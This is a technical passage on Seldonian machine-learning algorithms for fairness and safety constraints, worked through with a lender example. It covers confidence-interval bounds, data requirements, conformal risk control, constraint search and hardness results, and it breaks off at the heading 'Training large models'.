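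For the lender's rule, this general proof gives a looser bound than necessary. Any particular model has a true gap in only one direction. If it refuses creditworthy men more often, the bound can fail only if the men's true rate is above the upper end of its interval or the women's is below the lower end of its interval. Only two of the four possible errors matter, so each end could be given an error probability of δ/2. This would lower the upper bound on g from about −0.004 to about −0.009. A designer could use this tighter bound for absolute differences, but the same reasoning does not hold for every formula.

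### Where the parser loses precision

If the base-variable intervals are right, the upper bound on g is never too low. But it can be much too high, and then the algorithm rejects models that the same data could have shown to be acceptable.

The bound can be wider than necessary when a variable appears more than once in a formula, because the interval rules treat each appearance as a separate unknown. The men's false negative rate in the example lies in [0.147, 0.213], so if a formula subtracts this rate from itself, the rules give [−0.066, 0.066], although the answer is always zero. The toolkit detects repeated variables and computes their bounds only once, so it does not use extra δ on them. But when it combines the intervals, it still allows the two copies to take different values.

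This affects the formula for limiting a standard deviation, MSE − (mean error)² − c², if the user types the square as the mean error times itself. If the mean error lies in [−0.1, 0.2], the product rule gives [−0.02, 0.04] for the square. A square cannot be negative, so the lower end should be zero. Because the formula subtracts the square, the upper bound on g is 0.02 higher than necessary.

The same thing can happen when no name appears twice. The false positive rate and the true negative rate always add to 1, but the toolkit bounds them as separate base variables, so it gives their sum an interval with some width. Similarly, the Fairlearn version of disparate impact compares the positive rate for men with the overall positive rate, which includes those same men.

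As a result, two formulas for the same rule can lead to different decisions. Take treatment equality, which compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives in two groups. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.5, and FN and FP lie in [0.08, 0.10] for both women and men. If the user types the ratios, each one lies in [0.8, 1.25]. They differ by at most 0.45, so the upper bound on g is −0.05 and the model passes. If the user first multiplies through by the denominators, one of the two resulting constraints is

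FN(women)·FP(men) − FN(men)·FP(women) − 0.5·FP(women)·FP(men) ≤ 0

Its upper bound is 0.01 − 0.0064 − 0.0032 = 0.0004, and the model fails.

The version with ratios uses each variable once. In such a formula, the root interval is exactly the range of values g could take given the intervals on the base variables, so no rewriting could make it tighter. Multiplying out was useful when the user had to supply an unbiased estimator, but it is harmful here because it makes both FP terms appear twice.

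Ratios also cause a problem when the denominator might be zero. Suppose a lender offers fast-track approval to 2% of 2,000 men and 12% of 2,000 women, and the rule is that women's rate must be at least 0.8 times men's. With the same margin as before, the interval for men is [−0.013, 0.053], since Hoeffding's formula can give a negative lower end even for a rate. One divided by a number in that interval could be arbitrarily large, positive or negative. The toolkit treats an undefined upper bound as infinity, so the model fails the safety test. This is safe, but it rejects a model that, given these data, almost certainly meets the rule.

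Multiplying out does help here, because the constraint 0.8·PR(men) − PR(women) ≤ 0 has an upper bound of about −0.044, so the model passes comfortably. A designer could also cut the men's interval off at zero, because the rule needs only the upper end of the men's rate. Neither change would be enough for a rule that limits the ratio from above. The lender would then need enough data to show that the denominator is not close to zero.

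Even when a formula uses each variable only once, its bound combines the worst cases for all of them. In the lender's example, the gap is largest when the men's rate is at the top of its interval and the women's is at the bottom. With independent samples, both errors are unlikely to be that large at once.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* provides some evidence that RobinHood is "overly conservative" in trying to achieve its guarantee. On the Drug data set, with a tolerance of 0.03, the paper's own method earned higher average rewards than RobinHood for both groups over 30 runs, with a similar or smaller gap between the groups. The comparison does not show how much of RobinHood's caution came from interval arithmetic and how much from requiring high confidence.

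### Adding base variables

The proof holds however the intervals are calculated, as long as each base variable has a valid one. A designer can therefore add new base variables without changing the parser or the rules for combining intervals. If the new quantity is an average, the toolkit's developers only need to supply a measure function that returns an estimate for each observation. For other quantities, or to bound an average in a different way, they can write a custom base node, which calculates its own confidence interval.

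The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.MEDCustomBaseNode* documents one such node, for the regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues. The node pairs each man in the data with a woman, subtracts her prediction error from his, and bounds the average of these differences directly, so the formula contains one base variable instead of two.

The lender could do the same with its refusals, scoring each pair 1, 0 or −1. With 2,000 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.1 points for the gap, compared with 6.6 points when the software bounds the two rates separately. The improvement is small because the scores now cover a range twice as wide. With Student's t-test, the margin falls further, from 3.7 points to 2.3, because the test uses the actual spread of the differences, which reflects how rarely both rates are far off in opposite directions.

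Pairing works less well for groups of different sizes, because the software can form only as many pairs as there are people in the smaller group. With 3,800 creditworthy men and 200 creditworthy women, it would leave out 3,600 of the men. Hoeffding's margin would be about 19 points with pairing, compared with 12.9 with separate intervals.

Custom base variables can also describe more than averages. Niekum, da Silva and colleagues developed high-confidence bounds on other properties of a policy's return (the total reward it earns), including its variance and quantiles. Their method uses data collected under a different policy, as a Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithm must. A designer could make the variance a single base variable, so users could limit it without writing a formula that squares a mean. UMass also lists entropy and CVaR (the average over the worst outcomes) as quantities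 that might support new kinds of constraint.

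## How much data a constraint requires

When the parser's bound is too loose, the safety test rejects acceptable models, and the usual remedy is more held-out data. A constraint is statistically tractable if a feasible amount of data is enough for the test to pass models that satisfy it. The amount needed depends heavily on the form of the constraint, even among constraints on the same error rates.

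### A difference and a ratio

Take again the model that refuses 18% of creditworthy men and 15% of creditworthy women, with δ = 0.05. The lender is considering two rules. One limits the gap between the rates to ten points in either direction. The other says that neither rate may be more than 1.5 times the other. Both rules need both ends of both intervals, so each end gets δ/4 = 0.0125. If the held-out data contain m creditworthy people in each group, Hoeffding's margin is

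ε = √(ln(1/0.0125) / (2m)), which gives m = ln(80) / (2ε²) ≈ 2.191/ε²

Under the first rule, the largest gap consistent with the intervals is (0.18 + ε) − (0.15 − ε) = 0.03 + 2ε. Keeping this at or below 0.1 requires ε ≤ 0.035, so the lender needs about 1,789 people per group.

Under the second rule, the largest possible ratio is (0.18 + ε)/(0.15 − ε), which must be at most 1.5. Multiplying out gives 0.18 + ε ≤ 0.225 − 1.5ε, so ε ≤ 0.045/2.5 = 0.018. The lender now needs about 6,763 people per group, nearly four times as many.

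Part of the increase comes from a stricter limit. When the women's rate is 15%, a ratio of 1.5 allows the men's rate to reach 22.5%, a gap of 7.5 points instead of ten. A difference rule with a limit of 7.5 points would need about 4,330 people per group. The rest comes from the division, because any error in the women's rate is multiplied by 1.5.

A ratio rule needs much more data when the rates are low. If the model refused only 1.8% of creditworthy men and 1.5% of creditworthy women, the difference rule would need about 930 people per group and the ratio rule about 676,000. The difference rule needs so few because it is so loose at these rates. It would let the men's rate rise to 11.5%, more than seven times the women's.

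These figures assume that the sample rates equal the true rates. In about half of all samples, the observed gap would be larger than the true one, and the algorithm would return NSF. For a 90% chance of passing, the lender needs roughly 2,700 people per group for the difference rule and 10,200 for the ratio rule. These numbers include only the held-out data used in the safety test, so if the test gets 60% of the records, the difference rule needs about 4,500 creditworthy people per group in total. According to UMass, how best to divide the data between candidate selection and the safety test is an open problem.

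The required sample grows with the inverse square of the slack, which is the distance between the model's true value and the limit. Halving the slack therefore quadruples the data required. Higher confidence requires much less additional data, because the failure probability δ appears only inside a logarithm. For the difference rule, cutting δ fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, less than doubles the requirement, from 1,789 to about 3,390.

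### More variables, smaller groups, rarer harms

Because of the same logarithm, adding base variables raises the data requirement slowly. Suppose the lender also limits the gap in false positive rates to ten points, and the observed gap is again three points. The formula now has four base variables, each end of an interval gets δ/8, and the requirement rises by 16% to about 2,070. But false positive rates are measured on people who are not creditworthy, so the lender also needs about 2,070 of them in each group.

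A limit on all 45 pairwise gaps between ten groups involves only ten base variables. If the highest and lowest rates are 18% and 15%, each group needs about 2,450 people. That is 37% more than with two groups, but the total rises from about 3,600 people to about 24,500.

Constraints on intersecting groups need even more data. Suppose the held-out data contain 20,000 creditworthy applicants, of whom half are women, 10% belong to an ethnic minority and 15% are under 25. If these attributes are independent, only 150 applicants are young minority women. Hoeffding's margin for their false negative rate, again with 0.0125 for each end, is 12 points, so no model could be shown to meet a ten-point limit. Even if the comparison group were large enough for its margin to be negligible, a model with a true gap of three points would need 448 young minority women to pass, or about 60,000 creditworthy applicants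 in total. Users can easily add another attribute through an interface, but each one can shrink the sample several-fold.

Rare harms are expensive for a different reason. Suppose a harm must occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If its true probability is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p = 0.0001 with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

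n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

The user needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which for the chess robot means watching 30,000 games without an injury. One injury would raise the requirement to about 47,400 games. Even a robot ten times safer than the rule requires would have a 26% chance of injuring someone in the first 30,000 games.

### Hoeffding, Student's t and bounds in between

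Hoeffding's inequality would need about 150 million clean trials for the same claim. It uses only the range of the measurements, so it allows for as much variation in a harm that almost never happens as in a coin toss. Student's t-test, which uses the observed spread, needs about 570 people per group for the lender's difference rule and about 2,100 for the ratio rule, roughly a third as many as Hoeffding's inequality needs for those rules.

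The t-test's normality assumption is safest for large samples, which for a rare harm can mean tens of thousands of measurements. If the held-out data contain no harms, the sample standard deviation is zero, so the t-test's upper bound is zero regardless of the number of trials. Suppose a model causes harm once in 1,000 uses, ten times the limit, and the safety test uses 500 trials. The chance of seeing no harm is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm would then return this unacceptable model in about 61% of runs, even though the user set δ to 5%.

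A designer can get tighter bounds without assuming normality. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with a second inequality by Bentkus. The sharper form uses the fact that an average of zeros and ones varies less when it is close to zero. If there are no failures in n trials, it gives exactly the (1 − p)ⁿ calculation above, and therefore 30,000 instead of 150 million. For the lender's difference rule, it would need just under 1,000 people per group. An algorithm that used it would still be Seldonian without qualification, so for simple rates there is little reason to accept either the larger data requirement of the basic Hoeffding bound or the risk of the t-test.

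### One band for many constraints

So far each base variable has needed its own share of δ. But many statistics describe the same distribution, and a designer can bound that whole distribution at once. Let F(x) be the probability that a measurement is at most x, and F̂(x) the share of n independent measurements that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest error anywhere on the curve:

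Pr(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε for some x) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true curve stays within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed curve at every point. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a single two-sided interval.

Suppose a model predicts how much each borrower will repay, and the lender wants to limit the share of predictions that are wrong by more than $100, by more than $200, and so on for 40 thresholds. With 2,000 borrowers and δ = 0.05, separate Hoeffding intervals each have a margin of 4.3 percentage points. The DKW band covers all 40 thresholds with a margin of 3.0 percentage points. Separate intervals would need twice as many borrowers to reach that margin.

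The band also gives bounds on statistics other than the overall average, such as the median error or the average of the worst 5% of errors. The software finds an upper bound by searching for the curve inside the band that makes the statistic largest. Because all the bounds hold simultaneously, the lender can look at the data before choosing which statistic to constrain, as long as the model stays the same.

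A single confidence band can bound several statistics only if they all describe the same distribution. Ten groups still need ten bands, and δ must be divided among them. For a yes-or-no decision the band adds nothing, because a single rate already describes the whole distribution. The band also does not let the algorithm test more models, because each model has its own distribution of errors.

When reinforcement learning data come from an older policy, past episodes count with unequal weights that may not add up to one, so it is unclear whether DKW applies. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) instead bounds the curve at a few chosen points and divides δ by the number of points, however many constraints the user adds. Since F never decreases, these bounds also limit the curve between the points. The paper's bounds on the mean and variance often nearly matched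 or beat earlier bounds designed for just one of those quantities.

### Running the algorithm again

When the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), the user will probably want to change something and try again. UMass researchers warn that the next run must use entirely new data for the safety test. Otherwise, each new attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. Also, if the user adjusts the model to improve the bounds from the first test, the new model depends on the held-out data, so the proof doesn't cover even one retest on that data.

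This is not a problem if the user loosens the tolerance but keeps the same model. The intervals on the model's base variables remain valid with probability 1 − δ, and the user can apply them to any formula over those variables. A lender whose model failed a three-point limit could therefore check it against a five-point limit on the same data. The lender could not have the algorithm search for a new model under the five-point limit and then test that model on the same data with the full δ.

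Another option is to keep the model and collect more data. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, so testing again after every batch gives a bad model many chances to pass. UMass suggest confidence sequences as a possible solution. These are wider intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) extends confidence sequences to entire distributions, with bands that cover every quantile and remain valid whenever the user stops. A designer could use such bands to let users add data until the model passes.

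If the model has to change, the designer can plan for several attempts by allotting δ/2 to the first, δ/4 to the second, δ/8 to the third and so on. These shares never add up to more than δ, so the union bound covers all the attempts, provided that the user learns only that the earlier models failed, not by how much. The lender's difference rule would then need about 2,070 people per group for a first attempt and 3,200 for a fifth.

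Learn then Test reduces the data needed to check several models on the same sample, if the user can order the models in advance. The method starts with a trained model that has an adjustable setting, such as the score above which a lender approves a loan. Testing 20 settings at δ/20 each would raise the lender's requirement from 1,789 to about 3,010 people per group. Fixed sequence testing avoids this increase by testing the settings in a predetermined order, usually from the most cautious to the least, giving each test the full δ, and stopping at the first failure.

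The guarantee holds because the procedure can certify a bad setting only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If that test fails, the procedure stops. The user can choose any setting that passed, even by comparing their accuracy on the same data. Angelopoulos and colleagues report large gains over dividing δ equally among the settings. A Seldonian designer could use the procedure by having candidate selection produce an ordered list of models and running the parser's bound on each in turn. But a poor ordering can waste the data, because the first failure ends the search. If the first model fails, the user gains nothing from the rest of the list.

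### When more data is certain to help

A user who gets NSF would naturally expect a larger sample to fix the problem eventually. A theorem supports this for RobinHood, the fairness algorithm published at NeurIPS. As the amount of data grows without limit, the probability that RobinHood returns a model instead of NSF approaches 1, a property called consistency.

In the proof, the interval on each base variable shrinks to the true value as data accumulate, so the upper bound on g approaches g. Candidate selection then stops choosing models that violate the constraint or only just satisfy it. Once the candidate satisfies the constraint with a margin, it will pass a large enough safety test.

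Two assumptions matter most to someone writing a constraint. The first is that some model satisfies the constraint strictly, with g(θ) ≤ −ε for some positive ε. (The proof requires slightly more than this, because candidate selection aims for a small margin inside the limit.) A rule requiring exactly equal error rates fails this condition, because g is then an absolute gap, which can never be below zero. The upper bound on g stays above zero at any sample size, so the algorithm always returns NSF.

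The other condition is that g is a continuous function of the base variables, so that small errors in the rates cause only small errors in g. Every operator in the language is continuous except division, which is continuous only when the denominator is positive. Treatment equality, for example, divides a group's false negatives by its false positives. If a model never approves an uncreditworthy applicant, the denominator is zero and no amount of data will give a finite bound. If a model wrongly approves 0.5% of applicants, the ratio is finite, but with Hoeffding's inequality it takes about 101,500 applicants per group just to show that the denominator is not zero.

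The theorem also assumes that the utility estimates converge and that g and its estimates vary smoothly enough across models. It does not establish how much data is enough, and it covers only RobinHood, which its designers built partly to make the proof possible. The UMass researchers still do not know whether the tutorial's basic algorithm is consistent. They would also like an algorithm that returns NSF to estimate how much more data it needs. For a formula bounded by Hoeffding's inequality, the arithmetic above gives a rough estimate, and the algorithm could do this calculation with the candidate-selection data, without revealing anything about the held-out records.

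### Guarantees that hold on average

A weaker guarantee can require less data. Conformal risk control tunes a setting so that the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration data and the next case, is at most α. Its standard form requires a monotone loss, one that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives the rule that, for losses between 0 and 1, the total loss on the n calibration cases, plus 1, must be at most α(n + 1).

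With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, the conformal rule allows 99 losses. A Hoeffding test with δ = 0.05 allows only 61, and an exact binomial test allows a little over 80. To limit a harm to 1 in 10,000, the conformal rule needs 9,999 trials without harm, while the exact binomial test needs about 30,000.

A Seldonian algorithm saves data because its guarantee doesn't limit how far a model can exceed the limit on harm, only how often this happens. Suppose the limit is 5%. A method that gives half its users a model with a 1% harm rate and the other half a model with a 9% rate meets the limit on average, but half the users have an unacceptable model. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 allows at most 5% of users to end up over the limit, though in principle their models could cause harm every time.

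A limit on the average risk can be converted into a Seldonian guarantee, which bounds the probability that the risk exceeds α, but the limit on the average must be stricter than α. If a nonnegative risk averages at most αδ, then by Markov's inequality it exceeds α with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the user would have to demand an average 20 times lower than α. Conversely, if the loss never exceeds B, a Seldonian guarantee keeps the average risk below α + δB.

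Learn then Test gives a high-confidence guarantee that the risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a behavioural constraint with g equal to the risk minus α, and the method abstains if no setting passes. The risk need not be monotone, and the user can limit several risks together. In the method's main form, each risk is the average of a loss between 0 and 1. For unbounded losses, the guarantee is only approximate and improves with sample size, roughly like that of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

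*Conformal Policy Control* offers an average guarantee for any bounded loss, monotone or not. It assumes that the user already has a safe policy and wants to replace it with a better but untested one. The method caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the lender's current procedure refuses a certain applicant 30% of the time and the new model would refuse 90% of the time. The blended policy refuses 75% of the time with β = 1 and 37.5% of the time with β = 0.2. The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it, using reweighted data from past policies to estimate the loss, and stops before the estimate exceeds α.

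The user therefore gets a usable policy where a Seldonian algorithm would return NSF, even if someone else trained the new model. The guarantee has a correction, however:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·s

The term s measures how much β would change, relative to its size, if one observation were replaced. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and s = 0.02, the guaranteed limit is 6.9% instead of 5%. The proof also requires exact weights for the past data, but these require too much computation, so the implementation estimates them.

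Several methods proposed in 2026 handle losses that are not monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* also relies on stability, and the correction disappears when the loss is monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* compares this approach with replacing the loss by a monotone one, and proposes a third method that gives a finite-sample guarantee over a grid of settings without additional assumptions.

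An experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* shows that requiring high confidence can make a method more conservative in practice. A language model had answered medical questions, and the task was to filter its claims so that the share of false claims among those kept stayed below a chosen level. A stricter filter can raise this share, because it may remove a true claim and leave a false one. The experiment compared Learn then Test, which gives a high-confidence guarantee, with the paper's conformal method for non-monotone losses. Over 25 random splits of the data, both kept the share within the limit, but the conformal method retained more true claims.

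Another weakness of the average guarantee for the lender is that opposite errors can cancel, because the gap between two groups can be positive or negative. If half of all lenders got models that refused women ten percentage points more often than men, and the reverse was true for the other half, the average gap would be zero.

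## How hard it is to find a model that satisfies a constraint

Even with unlimited data, the algorithm has to find a model that meets the user's rule. A class of constraints is computationally tractable if the time needed to find such a model grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of records, the number of model parameters and the length of the formula. Checking a given model is usually fast, because it takes only one pass over the held-out data and a few steps of arithmetic. Finding a model that will pass the check can be far harder, because the algorithm has infinitely many to choose from.

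### Candidate selection

A Seldonian algorithm does its searching in candidate selection. The most accurate model may well fail the safety test, so the search tries to predict the result of the test for each model it considers. UMass' tutorial *Candidate Selection* gives the prediction for a constraint bounded with Student's t-test. A model should pass if

μ̂ + 2·(σ̂/√|D₂|)·t ≤ 0

Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates of g on the candidate data, |D₂| is the number of held-out records, and t is the percentile of Student's t-distribution. The search uses the size of the held-out set but never its contents. The factor of 2, which the real safety test omits, is there because the search picks whichever model looks best on the candidate data, and that model looks best partly by luck.

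The search then maximises a score. A model expected to pass scores its estimated utility, and any other model scores −100,000 minus the sum of its positive predicted bounds. The constant keeps failing models from outscoring passing ones. The sum guides the search among failing models, which would otherwise all have the same score.

The tutorial maximises this score with Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time. RobinHood uses CMA-ES, which draws a batch of parameter settings from a normal distribution, scores them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that scored best. Both are black-box methods that use only the score, so the designer can accept any formula that the parser can bound. According to the Seldonian Toolkit documentation, candidate selection always returns a model, even if that model has little chance of passing.

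Doubling the margin means that candidate selection needs more data. Suppose the lender applies its ten-point rule with 2,000 creditworthy people of each gender in the held-out data. Hoeffding's margin for each rate is 3.3 points, so candidate selection would use 6.6. Even a model with no gap then has a predicted gap of up to 13.2 points, so no model can get past the barrier. The search then minimises only the predicted bound and ignores accuracy. It could choose a model that refuses everyone, which has no gap and would pass the real safety test. A model with no gap could get past the barrier with about 3,500 people per group. The earlier model with a three-point gap would need about 7,150, four times as many as the safety test requires.

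Black-box search slows down when a model has many parameters, so the toolkit also offers gradient descent on a Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = loss(θ) + Σ λᵢ·Uᵢ(θ)

Uᵢ is the predicted upper bound for constraint i. The software changes θ to lower L and changes each λᵢ to raise L. The weight λᵢ grows while the model breaks constraint i and shrinks towards zero once the model satisfies it. When accuracy and the constraint conflict, the search can swing back and forth across the limit. The Seldonian Toolkit developers dampen this with Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients, and report that it helped in every problem they had tried. At the end, the software keeps the model with the lowest loss among those predicted to pass. The developers also used gradient descent to recreate a classification experiment that Thomas and colleagues had run with black-box search.

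### Why formulas are hard to search

Gradient descent is dependable when a problem is convex. The usual conditions, given in the lecture notes *Convex optimization*, are that the objective and all inequality constraints are convex functions and all equality constraints are affine (linear plus a constant). If two parameter settings satisfy the constraints of such a problem, so does every setting on the line between them.

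Rules about error rates break this condition even for very simple models. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off. The lender approves everyone if the cut-off is very low and refuses everyone if it is very high, so neither extreme produces a gap between women and men. With a cut-off in the middle, the lender might refuse 40% of creditworthy women and 25% of creditworthy men. The acceptable cut-offs then lie in two separate ranges, and a search that starts in one may never find the other.

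Yes-or-no decisions also leave the search without a useful gradient. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually changes nobody's decision, so the gradient of an error rate is zero almost everywhere, and the rate jumps whenever a decision flips. Designers often substitute something smooth, such as the model's predicted probability of repayment, but a small difference in probabilities can produce a large difference in decisions. Suppose a model gives every creditworthy man a probability of 0.55 and every creditworthy woman 0.45. The average probabilities differ by only ten percentage points, yet a cut-off of 0.5 approves all of the men and none of the women.

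The functions abs, min and max add kinks, where the slope changes suddenly, but these are a smaller problem because the software can use the slope from either side. The Seldonian Toolkit loan example trains a logistic regression by gradient descent under a constraint that uses the min of two ratios. This min has a kink where men and women have equal positive rates.

The same functions let users write "or", and that can make the search intractable. Suppose applicants fall into n types and the model can set the approval rate pᵢ for each type freely. A user could write

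max(p₁, 1 − p₂, p₃) ≥ 0.9

A user can write a rule that requires the model to approve at least 90% of type 1, or at most 10% of type 2, or at least 90% of type 3. A list of such rules is a form of 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of three-way "or" conditions. Any model that meets all the rules gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem (where pᵢ is the approval rate for type i, pᵢ ≥ 0.9 means yes and anything lower means no), and any solution gives such a model. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an acceptable model in every case.

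The toolkit's operators are enough to write these rules, so no designer can promise a fast search for every set of rules a user might write, although checking a proposed model against the list is still easy. An NSF can therefore mean that the search failed, even when the data are plentiful and an acceptable model exists. If the rules were linear in the rates and users could join them only with "and", finding the rates would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

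### What narrower classes of constraint make possible

Most fair-classification methods restrict the constraints in some such way, and their designers can then prove more about the search. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, accept one of the narrowest classes. For a linear model with score θᵀx, they limit the covariance between the score and group membership z:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)·θᵀxᵢ ≤ c

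This constraint is linear in θ, so combining it with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, gives a convex problem. A standard solver then finds the best model that satisfies the constraint.

The result does not guarantee anything about approval rates. Suppose every man scores 0.2, while 90% of women score −0.1 and the other 10% score 2.9. Both groups average 0.2, so the covariance is zero, but a cut-off at zero approves every man and only 10% of the women. The lender would also have to choose c, which is about as hard to interpret as a penalty weight. Zafar and colleagues extended the idea to error rates in a companion paper from the same year, but those constraints are not convex, so the solver may stop at a model that is only locally the best.

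*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) constrains the actual decisions. The method accepts any set of linear inequalities on conditional averages, provided that the condition doesn't depend on the model. A user can therefore constrain the refusal rate among creditworthy women, but not the default rate among approved applicants, because who is approved depends on the model. The method reduces the constrained problem to a series of cost-sensitive classification problems, which penalize some mistakes more than others.

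Take the lender's original three-point rule and the same 10,000 records as in the OmniFair example, with 2,000 creditworthy women and 4,000 creditworthy men.

1. Pick a weight λ and aim to minimise the error rate plus λ·(FNR(women) − FNR(men) − 0.03).
2. Turn this into a cost for each mistake. As with OmniFair's weights, the costs are 1 + 5λ for refusing a creditworthy woman, 1 − 2.5λ for refusing a creditworthy man and 1 for wrongly approving anyone.
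3. Train an ordinary learning algorithm with these costs.
4. Measure the gap. If it is above three points, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ. Then return to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, return a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

Suppose the training algorithm can return two good models. Model A has an error rate of 10% and a gap of six points. Model B has an error rate of 12% and a gap of −1 point, so it refuses creditworthy men slightly more often. The algorithm returns A when λ is below about 0.29 and B when λ is above that. No λ yields a model with a gap of exactly three points, so the procedure alternates between the two. A mixture that uses A for four applicants in seven has a gap of exactly three points and an error rate of 10.9%, which is lower than B's.

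Mixing models gets around the lack of convexity because the error rate and the gap of a mixture are weighted averages of those of its models, which makes the problem linear in the weights. The drawback for the lender is that chance decides which model applies, so an applicant whom A would refuse and B would approve could get either decision. If λ goes above 0.4, the penalty for refusing a creditworthy man becomes negative, so refusing him improves the training objective. The reduction therefore relabels him as uncreditworthy.

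Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the weights at a constant B and stop when neither player in this game between models and weights could gain more than ν by changing strategy. The mixture's training error is then within 2ν of the best possible, and it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. The number of rounds grows with (B/ν)² and only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. But the proof assumes that step 3 always finds the best model for the current weights. Finding it is NP-hard for linear classifiers in general, so in practice users use an approximate method such as logistic regression.

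They also prove that the excess on new data shrinks as the sample grows, by an amount that depends on how complex the models are. This result doesn't certify that a particular model meets the user's limit, and Hoag and colleagues list the method among those without a high-confidence guarantee.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, add linear-fractional constraints, which divide one linear combination of rates by another. The default rate among approved applicants has this form, and so does the ratio of false negatives to false positives in treatment equality. They handle a fraction by guessing the range it should lie in. For treatment equality with tolerance ε, a solver could guess a value ℓ and require each group's ratio to lie between ℓ and ℓ + ε. Multiplying by the denominator then gives two linear constraints per group:

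FN − ℓ·FP ≥ 0 and FN − (ℓ + ε)·FP ≤ 0

The right value of ℓ isn't known in advance, so the solver tries a grid of values and keeps the best model. Each value gives a tractable problem, and a finer grid means solving more of them. The algorithm comes close to the best fair classifier if it has a good estimate of the distribution the data come from, which may be hard to get when applicants have many features.

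*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness, Recall, Churn, and Other Goals* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for models trained by gradient descent, including neural networks. The method accepts rate constraints, which limit a weighted sum of the model's prediction rates on chosen sets of data. Besides setting fairness rules, a user can limit churn, for instance by requiring that at most 5% of applicants get a different decision than the current model would give them.

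Their method uses two versions of each constraint. It updates the model's parameters using the gradient of a smooth substitute, and the weights λ using the true rates. If the gap is ten points under the substitute but 100 points in the actual decisions, λ keeps rising. With m constraints, the method can return a mixture of at most m + 1 models. The mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints and does about as well as the best model that satisfies the smooth ones. For neural networks, the proof again assumes a training step that finds near-optimal parameters, which gradient descent may not do.

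Arbitrary formulas cover all these classes, as long as the designer provides the base variables. However, candidate selection is then not guaranteed to find a model close to the best, or even an acceptable one. The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test, whose proof holds however badly the search went. Proofs for the narrower methods cover the search instead, and don't establish whether the model meets the exact limit on new data.

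### What is provably hard

Equalised odds is easy to satisfy, because a model that refuses everyone has the same error rates in every group. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that it is hard to satisfy while staying close to the best achievable accuracy. They consider linear predictors and measure accuracy with the hinge loss, a convex stand-in for the error rate. Without a fairness rule, a computer can minimise this loss in polynomial time.

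Woodworth and colleagues prove that, if certain random logical formulas are hard to refute, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a predictor whose decisions approximately satisfy equalised odds and whose loss is within a small constant of the best fair linear predictor's. A convex loss doesn't help, because the constraint still depends on yes-or-no decisions.

The relaxation replaces the rule on decisions with one on correlations: the score may be correlated with group membership only as much as its correlation with the true outcome explains. For a linear predictor, this is a linear constraint on the weights, so the problem becomes convex again. The relaxed rule would be equivalent to equalised odds if the scores, groups and outcomes were jointly Gaussian. Lending data are not Gaussian, so a model could satisfy the relaxed rule and still have unequal error rates.

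Another way to avoid this difficulty is to train a model without the rule and then randomise some of its decisions until the error rates match. This is fast, but Woodworth and colleagues show that the result can be much less accurate than the best fair predictor. A Seldonian algorithm is also compatible with the theorem because it does not guarantee near-optimal accuracy.

Even checking a given model can be hard if a rule covers too many groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) starts from models that look fair on each attribute separately. For example, a lender might approve every man from the north, every woman from the south and no one else. If each combination of gender and district is equally common, men, women, northerners and southerners all have an approval rate of 50%, but southern men and northern women have a rate of zero.

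The natural remedy is to protect every group that a user could define by combining attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3²⁰ groups, about 3.5 billion. If the rule weights each group's gap by the group's share of the population, then by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, checking all of them requires only about seven times as much data as checking one. But checking them one at a time takes 3.5 billion times as long.

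A better search algorithm can't avoid this difficulty in general. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. Researchers believe this is intractable in the worst case, even for groups defined only by attributes joined with "and".

Kearns and colleagues replace the exact audit with a game between a learner, which proposes models, and an auditor, which looks for the group with the largest violation. If both solve their own problems exactly, the game reaches a nearly fair mixture of models in a polynomial number of rounds. The experiments use fast approximate methods for both. If the approximate auditor misses a group, the user gets a model that mistreats that group and no warning, whereas a failed Seldonian search gives the user a poor model or an NSF.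 The check becomes exact again if the rule is limited to a short list of named groups. The toolkit in effect requires this, because users have to type each group into the formula.

### Training large models

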